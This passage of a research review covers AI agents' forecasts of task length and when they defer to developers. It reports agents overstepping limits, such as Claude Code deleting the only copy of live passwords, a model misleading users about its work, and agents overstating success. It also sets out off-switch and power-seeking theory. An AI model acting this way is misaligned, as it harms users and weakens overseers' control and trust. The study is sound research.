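Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra all distinguish short tasks from long ones. β would be 0 if an agent's forecast didn't change with the task, and 1 if tasks that take ten times as long got forecasts ten times as long. The estimated β was 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so a task that took ten times as long got a forecast about 8 times as long from the first two and about 13 times as long from Astra.

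Earlier models did much worse in a preliminary study on a single benchmark, in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually forecast about 90 minutes whatever the program, with β at 0.24 and 0.19 respectively. Opus 4.8 still looked accurate because its runs happened to last 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time.

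Newer models may explain the improvement, but the choice of tasks may also have contributed. The eighteen benchmarks range from quick questions to days of research, so an agent can get a slope near 1 by recognising the kind of task, even if it can't tell which of two similar programs will take longer. A developer who has worked on both programs might be able to tell. Giving Opus 5 and Sol a program's documentation, or letting them try the program first, did not consistently improve their forecasts, and Sol's became longer.

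Each agent ran each task only once, so the results include ordinary variation between runs. The three agents come from two companies and all ran at their highest reasoning setting. Running time also depends on how fast the provider's servers respond, so a forecast in minutes can be wrong because the service was slow that day. A forecast in steps would avoid this error.

To learn from its past forecasts, an agent also has to know how long its earlier runs took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the full session available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues in the transcript, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two agents. The agents had been reading the time off their logs, so an agent without such logs would have little basis for correcting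 its forecasts.

### Overestimating time and overestimating success

Agents that overestimate how much time they will need can still be far too confident that their work will be correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks that required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability that the work was correct.

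After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, Gemini 3 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.5 61%. Their true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Before the work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

The estimates also did little to separate successful tasks from failed ones. When a random success was paired with a random failure, the estimate made after the work was higher for the success in 51% to 58% of pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. For estimates made before the work, the range was 53% to 64%, although the agent had seen less. The differences between the before and after results are within the margin of error, but one case shows how seeing the work could make an estimate worse. An agent gave a browser change a 45% chance of success beforehand because it depended on a setting name that would be hard to find. After seeing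 a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Agents became less confident as they worked, on successful tasks as well as failed ones. Claude's confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it dropped slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. An agent that took this drop as evidence that the task was harder than the developer had forecast would often be wrong.

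Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, brought its probability estimates closer to the true rates. For Claude and Gemini, it also seemed to separate successes from failures better, though the sample was too small to be sure.

An agent can overestimate both how long a task will take and its chance of success, because the running time ends when the agent decides it has finished, whereas success depends on whether the result passes the tests. Suppose an agent forecasts 30 minutes and a 90% chance of success on a repair that has three causes. It fixes the first cause in ten minutes and stops, believing the job is done. Its time forecast was three times too high and its confidence was misplaced, both because it missed the other two causes.

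In AgentTime's preliminary runs, GPT-5.5 overestimated both how long it would take and how well it would score. It forecast 72 minutes on average for programs on which it spent 17.5 minutes, and it overestimated its final score by about 20 percentage points. In a later set of runs, however, Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores.

A short run is therefore weak evidence that a task was short. If an agent measures length by the time needed for a correct result, some forecasts that AgentTime counts as too high may have been too low. When a developer says "about an hour" and the agent stops after ten minutes, the agent should consider that the forecast may have been right and the work may be unfinished.

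### Upper bounds and runs stopped early

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) forecast an agent's time to success, measured in interactions such as tool calls or rounds of editing and testing. Before each task, their method gives an upper bound on that time rather than a single best guess. With a target of 90%, the agent should succeed within the bound on at least nine tasks in ten.

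The basic method adjusts the bounds after each task. It raises later bounds if the task needed more interactions than the bound allowed, and lowers them slightly if it didn't. At a target of 90%, the upward adjustment is nine times as large as the downward one, so the bounds settle where about one task in ten exceeds them.

This no longer works when a user stops a run early to save money. Suppose the bound is 40 interactions and the user stops at 25, with the task unfinished. The run might have succeeded by the 40th interaction or needed 100. Counting every such run as a miss makes the bounds needlessly high, while ignoring unobserved misses makes them too low.

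One remedy is to continue a random sample of stopped runs in a test environment. If each run has a one-in-four chance of selection, each observed miss counts as four, to account for the three that on average were not selected. The resulting count is correct on average, but its occasional large jumps lead to bounds well above what the target requires.

Lotan and colleagues reduce the jumps in the count by using a predicted chance of a miss. Suppose the prediction is 10% and one run in four continues and is observed. An unobserved run then counts as 0.1 of a miss, an observed run that stays within its bound as −0.3, and an observed miss as 3.7. If the true miss rate is 20%, the average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.2 × 3.7 − 0.8 × 0.3), which is exactly 0.2. The average would be the same whatever the prediction, but a good prediction makes the count vary less. The method also selects the runs most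 worth continuing within a fixed average budget.

The researchers tested the new method on software repairs, medical literature searches and instruction-following tasks. Where they compared the bounds, unadjusted predictions fell short of the 90% target, and the simple weighting exceeded it with unnecessarily high bounds. The new method came closer to 90% with lower bounds. In the software test, the outcome was the number of interactions logged per run, which equals the time to success only if the run succeeded.

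Agents fail many tasks no matter how long they work, and no finite bound on time to success can cover those tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, succeeded on 35% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' sample, so no such bound could hold for 90% of them. The guarantee also holds only on average over a stream of tasks, and it is looser when the stream is short. A bound could therefore hold for nearly all easy tasks but only half of the hard ones.

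Such a bound suits a rent-or-buy decision better than a best guess, because it describes how long a task could plausibly last. It could also draw on the developer's forecast, since the prediction model can use anything known before the task starts. The model would learn from past tasks how much weight to give that forecast. This is an inference, as the published tests used no human forecasts.

### When agents build tools

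Good forecasts help only if the agent acts on them. Wang and Xu's benchmark tests this directly by having models choose when to use three scripts on a stream of 60 problems. Three common problem types each made up about 28% of a stream, and five rare types each made up about 3%. The models were told only that there were eight types.

The researchers presented the same streams in four ways. The models either kept or passed coloured balls, claimed problem types without writing code, supplied code that nobody checked, or wrote scripts that had to work. The table gives the share of commitments that each model made the first time it saw a type:

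| Model | Coloured balls | Claims without code | Unchecked code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Three of the models became hasty when they had to supply code, even though its quality didn't affect the score, and Sol became hasty when the scripts had to work. Numeric problems alone didn't make the models hasty. GPT-5.4-mini's last figure is based on few scripts, because it wrote none in 13 of the 24 streams.

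Committing at a type's first appearance can be reasonable. Wang and Xu calculated that if an agent considers every mix of the eight types equally likely, committing at the first appearance earns almost as much (36.7 points) as waiting for the second (37.0). On the actual streams, waiting earns about 8 points more because Wang and Xu made three types far more common than the rest and placed a rare one among the first three problems, which a model couldn't have known at the start.

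The stronger evidence of poor judgement comes from a test in which the researchers deducted points from Claude Haiku for each commitment. At 24 points each, the best plan in hindsight commits to almost nothing. With balls, Haiku became more selective as the deduction rose, and at 24 points it committed at only about 6% of first sightings. When it had to supply code, it committed at 99%, about the same as with no deduction. Waiting gained Haiku little with balls, because it used up its allowance later anyway. It lost 33 points per stream with balls and 39 with code.

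Wang and Xu suggest letting one agent decide whether a tool is worthwhile and another write it, but they haven't tested this. After reinforcement learning on the ball game, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a smaller open model, made 6% of its commitments at first sight, down from 74%. But it showed no clear improvement when numeric problems replaced the balls.

These habits make deference hard to detect, because an agent that always writes a script immediately, whether or not more records are likely, will also write one after a developer forecasts 40 records.

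### What a stated figure does to an agent

Stating a length of time in the instructions can change how long an agent works. In another part of AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol five times as long and Fable 5.1 about twice as long. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, agents scored the same with the longest request as with the shortest. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 ended with the agent putting itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished.

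These were instructions, not forecasts, but an agent that mistakes "this should take two hours" for such an instruction could make the forecast come true by working for the full two hours. The developer's forecast would then seem accurate, and an agent that learned from the record would trust the next one too much.

Measuring deference requires an experiment that varies the forecast but keeps the task the same. Yin and Feng come close with requests that need a wider edit than their wording suggests. However, they mainly tested simulated policies, and they did not compare each request with a version that gave an accurate hint.

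Wang and Xu's streams would suit such an experiment. A researcher could tell the model how often each problem type will recur, giving true figures in some streams, false ones in others and none in the rest. A model might normally write a script the first time it sees a problem type. If it didn't write one after reading "this type will come up once", it would be deferring to the forecast. If the type then kept coming up, the number of further appearances before the model wrote the script would show how long it relied on the false figure.

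## Arguments for and against deferring to the human

An experiment could measure how far an agent relies on a developer's figure, but it couldn't settle how far the agent should. The four main arguments for deferring are that the developer may know more about the task, the agent may not know what the developer wants, the agent's own reasoning may be faulty, and a developer can plan more easily around an agent that follows a stated figure. Much of the research behind these arguments concerns orders and preferences, but a forecast is a factual claim. A developer who forecasts 6 records when 100 are coming is wrong, whatever they want.

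### Deferring to whoever knows more

The argument from expertise has two premises. The developer knows more than the agent about how many records will come, and a decision-maker does better by using the beliefs of whoever knows more. If both are true, the agent should plan around the developer's forecast. The argument is about beliefs, so it applies directly to forecasts.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) state the second premise precisely. They propose that you defer to an expert if you would rather have every decision based on the expert's beliefs than on your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. If you totally trust an expert and learn only that their estimate of some quantity is at least 40, your own estimate is then at least 40 too. The same holds for every other quantity and number, and for "at most" as well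 as "at least". An estimate here is the average of all the values the expert thinks possible, weighted by probability. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

A simpler rule is to copy the expert's probabilities, but this fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance that somebody in sales is better informed. An agent that assumed the developer was the best-informed person and copied all their beliefs would have to be both certain and only 80% sure that the developer was best informed. Philosophers have repaired the rule by having the agent copy what the expert would believe after learning that they were the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired rule is too weak, because it can count an agent as deferring to somebody who the agent knows always favours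 the false answer. Total trust avoids both the contradiction and this weakness.

Trust can also be limited to one subject. *local trust*, a blog post based on the same paper, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who always puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. If you learn only that her figure is at least 75%, your own probability of rain becomes 75%. If you learn that it is exactly 75%, yours becomes 70%, because she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather use her probabilities than your earlier ones to decide any bet on rain, but you would do better by hearing her figure and lowering 75% to 70%.

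An agent that has heard the developer's forecast can combine the developer's beliefs with its own initial ones rather than choose between them. So even complete trust in the developer's knowledge only supports treating the forecast as strong evidence, not acting as if it were certain.

A forecast can also be right most of the time and still not warrant total trust. In the 6-or-40 example, the forecast of 6 is right 80% of the time, but the agent expects 12.8 records on average, so it doesn't totally trust an estimate of 6. If the developer means only that 6 is the most likely number, they may have the 40 in mind too, but the agent can't tell this from the number alone. A consistent tendency to underestimate also rules out total trust.

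In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) build on this result by asking when a person should hand decisions to an AI system that may know more than she does but have different goals. Handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement. If she preferred one act to another after learning the system's beliefs and goals, the system would have to prefer it too.

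Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet on it at an unknown price. The system will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She thinks it is so underconfident that rain is certain if its forecast is 60% and impossible if its forecast is 40%. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the system take or refuse the bet as by deciding without its forecast. At some prices, though, she would disagree with its choice after hearing the forecast.

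In another example, the harm from different aims outweighs the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but his payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. If Bob decides, Alice's average falls to about 1.92.

Herrmann and colleagues don't consider an AI system that defers to a person, so applying their work to that case is an inference. The part about beliefs should carry over, because total trust is only a relation between two sets of probabilities. The part about values changes, because the agent works for the developer and has no reason to discount the developer's wishes where they differ from its own aims. Those wishes matter to the forecast only if they affect the number the developer gives, as when the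 developer adds a buffer or states a target in the hope of keeping the job short.

The developer also gives the agent one number rather than a full set of beliefs, and the agent still has to choose a plan. In the paper, the AI system makes the decision itself, using everything it knows. The person in the paper can also choose whether to hand over the decision, while the agent has only the authority that the developer gives it.

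### Uncertainty about what the human wants

An agent may know more than the developer about the task and still not know what the developer would choose. If it aims to benefit the developer but is unsure whether an action would help, it does better to leave the decision to the developer, provided the developer tends to stop harmful actions and allow useful ones.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this into a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, but the robot has only probabilities for U. Switching off is worth 0. If p(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

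Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without the human.

Suppose an agent is considering building a tool for a developer. It estimates a 70% chance that the tool is worth 6 units to the developer, who could reuse it, and a 30% chance that it is worth −4, because the developer would have to maintain unwanted code. Building without asking is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 units on average. A developer who always decides correctly would allow the tool only if they wanted it, so asking first is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 units on average, a gain of 1.2.

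Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But the gain shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. If the developer decides wrongly with the same probability in both cases, the example gives these values:

| Chance of a wrong decision | Value of waiting | Gain over acting alone |
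|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.20 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 3.66 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 3.12 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 2.58 | −0.42 |

In this model, the agent would do better by not asking if the human's error rate is above about 22%. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the agent is certain what the action is worth and the human might choose wrongly, waiting for the human can only lose value.

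The paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain can be written as

Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here p′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the action's value.

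*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and says the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. Those assumptions seem especially unsuitable for forecasts, since a developer who doesn't know that 500 records are coming won't forecast better when the mistake is more serious.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument depends on the human knowing something about U that the robot doesn't. People usually know more than an agent about their own wishes, but not always about the number of records. Suppose the developer wants the least total work, and the agent's evidence gives a 90% chance of 40 records and a 10% chance of 6. Compared with doing everything by hand, building the tool at once saves 30 units if 40 come and wastes 4 if 6 come, an average saving of 26.6. A developer who is convinced that 6 are coming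 would reject the tool however many actually come, so waiting for that decision is worth 0 and Δ is −26.6. The agent has to respect a refusal as a limit, but it learns nothing from it about the number of records.

An agent that is unsure what the developer wants has a reason to let them choose once they have the facts, because the count alone doesn't show whether they would still want the whole job done. This uncertainty gives the agent no added reason to believe the developer's forecast.

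The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a user but works on only one of two versions of the operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the older system and 5 on the newer one. Running newer code on the older system crashes it, for a payoff of −5, while running older code on the newer system has a payoff of −1.

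If the assistant always asks permission but can't say which code it has, the best average result is 1. The user refuses on the older system because the code might crash it, and so misses the cases where the code would have worked. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that shares the user's goals can have a reason not to defer, even when the user is perfectly rational.

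But if the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user would run only matching code, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision without any loss. The records task is often like this, since only the agent has read the log and only the developer has seen the signed order.

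They also show that an assistant with less information may defer less. A developer who hides the log from the agent to make it more deferential could therefore make it less deferential.

### The agent's own mistakes

An agent may be confident that its evidence is better than the developer's and still be mistaken. If its reasoning has faults it can't detect, deferring to the developer may limit the damage.

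*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates the human's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that seems best on that estimate. The paper defines the "autonomy advantage" as how much better this robot does, on average, than one that always obeys.

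If the robot has a correct model of the human and uses the evidence ideally, its advantage over a robot that always obeys is never negative, and it is positive at some point unless the human always gives the best order. The robot must sometimes disobey to gain anything. The advantage is eventually larger with a human who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

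The robot can lose this advantage if its model omits features of an action that matter to the human. In the simulations, robots with such models disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

An agent can make the same kind of mistake with a forecast. Suppose the last five batches had about 5 records each, and the developer forecasts 40 because month-end batches are larger. If the agent's model ignores the time of the month, it will be confident that the developer is wrong when the developer is right. The batch then takes 40 units if the agent trusts the log completely and never builds the tool, but 15 if it builds when a sixth record arrives. The agent's mistake therefore wastes much less if its plan allows for being wrong, as plans with a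 worst-case guarantee do. Waiting for a sixth record takes only 5 units if the batch turns out to be small, while deferring to the developer and building at once takes 10 either way. Deferring is therefore the better plan once the agent sees more than a 50% chance that the developer is right.

One remedy in the paper is to give the robot a more complex model than it seems to need. For an agent, this could mean reserving some probability for reasons that don't appear in its data. Another remedy is an initial period of obedience. The robot follows the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had seen. With an adequate model, it nearly always would have, so if it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing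 and equally well when they weren't.

The agent can check a forecast more directly than a belief about a person's preferences, because it learns the true number of records when the task ends but never learns the person's true preferences. It could follow the developer's forecasts for the first ten tasks while recording its own estimates, then compare both with the results. The possibility that the agent's model is faulty is therefore a strong reason to defer at first, but a weaker one once its estimates have proved accurate.

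Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should lean towards obedience for now. Their results come from theory and small simulations, not from tests of language models. Kaddour and colleagues later found that agents greatly overestimated the chance that finished work was correct, which supports the premise that agents can be badly wrong about their own reliability.

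Making an agent doubt everything wouldn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty makes a robot more willing to wait, but that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies also makes it less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

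Obeying an order to stop is usually the cautious choice, but following a forecast may not be. If the developer forecasts 40 records, deferring means building a tool or buying storage at once, and the agent can't recover the time or money it spends. An agent that allows for its own mistakes has a reason to prefer a plan it can still change, which may mean doing the first few records by hand despite the forecast.

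### Predictability and open disagreement

A developer who forecasts 40 records has probably planned around that number, perhaps by setting aside time to review a tool. If the agent acts on the forecast, the developer can foresee what it will do and can change its behaviour by changing the number, even when the forecast is wrong.

An agent that adjusts forecasts without telling the developer risks correcting an error the developer has already fixed. Suppose the developer has been forecasting 40 records for batches that turn out to have 60, and the agent has learned to multiply the forecasts by 1.5. The developer then notices the error and starts to forecast 60, but the agent keeps multiplying and buys storage for 90. Each correction is sensible by itself, but together they waste a third of the storage. If the agent had used the stated number, the developer's correction would have been enough.

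However, predictability requires only that the developer knows how the agent will respond to a forecast. A developer who knows that the agent follows the Purohit rule, and knows the value of λ it uses, can predict its behaviour as easily as if the agent trusted every forecast completely. It is harder to predict a plan that depends on a random draw or on a log the developer hasn't seen. Predictability is therefore a reason to avoid hidden adjustments, but not a reason to avoid hedging by a known rule.

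Acting on a figure the agent knows is false can also be wasteful, as when the developer says 6 and the agent finds an order form for 100. If the agent follows the forecast and says nothing, the developer learns that the job took a long time, but not that the agent could have predicted this. The developer then has less chance to correct the agent, even though preserving that chance was one of the reasons to follow the figure.

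The usual reply is that the agent can comply and report its disagreement, for example by writing, "You expected 6 records, but the order form lists 100. I'm starting by hand, and a tool would save about 90 units." *tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay about how people defer to each other, describes deferring openly as respectable and deferring while pretending not to as the worst option. The same standard makes sense for an agent because the developer needs to know whose number the plan uses.

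A report also strengthens the case for letting the developer decide, because the developer then has the agent's evidence as well as their own. This follows from Garber and colleagues' result only if the report includes everything relevant and the developer reads it in time. The message "There may be more records than expected" leaves out most of the evidence in an order form for 100. Garber and colleagues also find that when the two sides can exchange only limited information, letting them exchange more sometimes makes the best plan less deferential.

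How much a report to the developer helps depends on whether the forecast is too low or too high. If the developer says 6 records and the agent expects 100, the agent can start by hand while it waits for an answer. Even if the developer replies only after nine records, building the tool then brings the total to 19 units of work instead of 100. If the developer says 40 and the agent expects 5, following the forecast means using 10 units immediately to build the tool, and a later report can't recover them. The agent should therefore report first and work by hand in the meantime. If the developer confirms the 40 after three records, waiting has added 3 units. If the developer agrees that only 5 are coming, waiting has saved 5.

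## Side effects, authorised limits and asking again

The competitive ratio measures the work a task takes but leaves out harm to anyone else. In the records example, the agent needs 10 units of work to build the tool. But suppose the tool also needs a standing credential, such as a key to the customer database that stays valid after the job is finished. Other people then have to store the key safely, watch for misuse and replace it if it leaks. If that takes them 10 units of work, the tool takes 20 units in total.

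The break-even point then moves from record 10 to record 20. If the agent still builds the tool at record 10 and exactly 10 records come, it does 9 by hand, spends 10 units on the tool and causes another 10 units of work for other people. The total is 29 units for a task that needed 10, a ratio of 2.9. An agent that counts only its own work would calculate the ratio as 1.9. Building at record 20 lowers the worst-case ratio to 1.95, including other people's work.

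The side effect can also change what the agent should do with a correct forecast. If the developer rightly says 15 records, building the tool saves the agent 5 units but leaves everyone together 5 units worse off than handwork would. But in the 6-or-40 example, the plan stays the same. When a seventh record arrives, 34 records remain, so building is worthwhile if the total burden on the agent and others is below 34 units.

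The side effect of a credential also depends on how long it stays valid, which may depend little on the number of records. If guarding a key takes 1 unit a week, a key that the agent cancels after a week adds 1 unit, while one forgotten for two years adds about 100. Underestimating this side effect breaks the guarantee. If an agent expects a side effect of 10 when it is really 90, it builds at record 20, and the total may reach 119 units on a task that needed 20.

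### Harm that has no price

Suppose the side effect does 990 units of harm to other people, which brings the total for building the tool to 1,000. Under the break-even rule, the agent processes 999 records by hand, then builds the tool and causes the harm. The ratio is still below 2. Under this rule the agent will cause any finite harm if the task goes on long enough, because a ratio measures harm only relative to the work. A ratio therefore can't represent an instruction never to cause the harm, however many records arrive.

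If the harm has no upper bound, every plan that might lead to it has an infinite ratio, so the ratio can't distinguish a plan with a 1% chance of the harm from a much less safe plan with a 50% chance.

An agent's good average performance over hundreds of tasks doesn't make up for irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a company's database passwords. Time saved on later tasks won't bring the passwords back, and perhaps nobody knew beforehand how much damage losing them would do. Buying skis is irreversible too, but the skier can't lose more than the price.

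The usual alternative is to leave such actions out of the calculation and set an authorised limit on them, which applies whether or not any forecast is accurate. The agent then chooses the best plan within the limit, but that plan can be inefficient. If the limit rules out the tool and 40 records arrive, the agent uses 40 units where 10 would have been enough, and the excess grows with every further record. Whoever set the limit can decide whether to keep it despite the excess.

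### Why a long task can justify more access

The longer an agent expects a task to be, the more resources it can justify using at the start. A forecast of 40 records justifies any tool with a total burden below 40. A forecast of 4,000 raises that limit to 4,000, which might allow a rented server, administrator rights or a private copy of the database. If the developer says 4,000 and only 3 records come, an agent that trusted the forecast has acquired all this unnecessarily and may still have the access afterwards.

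Researchers who study the risks of AI make a broader claim, known as instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as resources and continued operation because these help with so many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this claim. It measures an agent's power by how well the agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose between two gets 2/3. The paper proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping a range of options open is the best policy for most goals. The theorem describes optimal behaviour, and the paper leaves its extension to trained systems for later work.

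Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. An argument for catastrophe must establish the stronger claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and an agent processing invoices is not one of them.

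Treating acquiring access as a rent-or-buy decision is an inference, and the two theories fit together only loosely. Turner and colleagues average over many possible goals, while the records agent has one goal and is unsure how long the work will last. Keeping options open can also be a reason not to build, since the agent can't recover the 10 units. But Thorstad's distinction applies to both theories. A forecast of 4,000 records may show that administrator rights would be useful, but it neither shows that the agent will take them nor authorises it to.

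The rent-or-buy view does suggest one precaution. An agent can often rent access by requesting a permission that expires after each batch. Renewing it takes a little effort each time, but if the forecast turns out to be far too high, nobody has to keep secure a permission that the agent no longer needs.

### A wrong forecast and a breached limit

Suppose the developer forecasts 6 records and tells the agent to stay out of the customer database, but 40 records come. If the agent does them all by hand, it has respected the limit even though the forecast was wrong. If the developer had correctly forecast 40 records, the agent would still have breached the limit by using the database to build its tool.

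Acting on a wrong forecast wastes work, and the agent can reduce that waste with better evidence or a better choice of λ. Neither prevents the agent from exceeding its authorised limits, which is still a breach even if the tool saved 30 units. So evidence that agents exceed their limits doesn't show that they trust forecasts too much or too little.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond the scope of harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

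The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Before accepting one, the researchers checked that the agent could finish the task without overstepping, and that a scripted reckless run would set off more of the scenario's traps than a scripted cautious one. They then recorded about 7,500 runs by four coding agents with six underlying models. A run counted as overeager if the agent did at least one thing on the scenario's list of unauthorised actions. Three of the models ran in all four agents:

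| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 70% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 74% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 72% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 75% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, and it overstepped much less often than the other three products while completing at least as many tasks. The software around a model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because the products differ in other ways. OpenHands also had ten minutes per run instead of five, and the researchers left out its runs that timed out.

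The rates may be slightly too high. When two people reviewed 50 runs, they confirmed 19 of the 25 that the automatic rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. Qu and colleagues trace the false alarms to one kind of scenario, which makes up 15 of the 500 scenarios and so can add at most 3 percentage points to any rate.

Telling the agent its limits helped, but how much is unclear. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, the researchers ran Claude Code with and without a passage stating what the user had agreed to. Depending on the model, the rate was 0% to 3.9% with the passage and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, a difference of 11.9 to 17.2 points. In the full benchmark, they randomly varied the clarity of the limits along with four other features, such as the wording of the request and the number of distracting files. The difference between stating and omitting the limits was then only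 about 3 points for the two models they analysed, which could easily be chance.

Qu and colleagues say that the random variation diluted the effect and that the pilot scenarios were especially sensitive. Randomly varying other features wouldn't by itself shrink an average effect, so the passage probably helps a lot in some situations and little in others. The pilot results were also unstable. For one model, the rate without the passage was 21.1% in one set of runs and 6.6% in another. The full benchmark is the better guide to the average effect a developer can expect. Developers should still state the limits, because it takes only one sentence, but they shouldn't rely on that alone to protect the passwords.

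### What users report, and a cancelled release

Users' complaints cover a wider range of problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* sorts 6,623 failures described on Reddit into 23 categories. In the largest, which accounts for 15% of the failures, agents kept running without making progress. In 4% of the failures, agents took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and in about 5% they stopped before the job was done. Only 0.5% involved agents keeping to a plan after it was out of date, which is the closest category to trusting a forecast that has proved wrong.

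These shares of complaints are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, how often people had met a failure was almost unrelated to its share of the complaints. These users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints probably underrepresent these failures. For example, a user sees at once that an agent has stopped early, but may not discover for months that it kept a key to the database.

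OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, partly because the model didn't stay within its limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model sometimes carried on without checking with the user and used outside services when this could be risky. It also sometimes misled users about what it had done. The model was better than its predecessor at doing complex jobs alone, and Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date.

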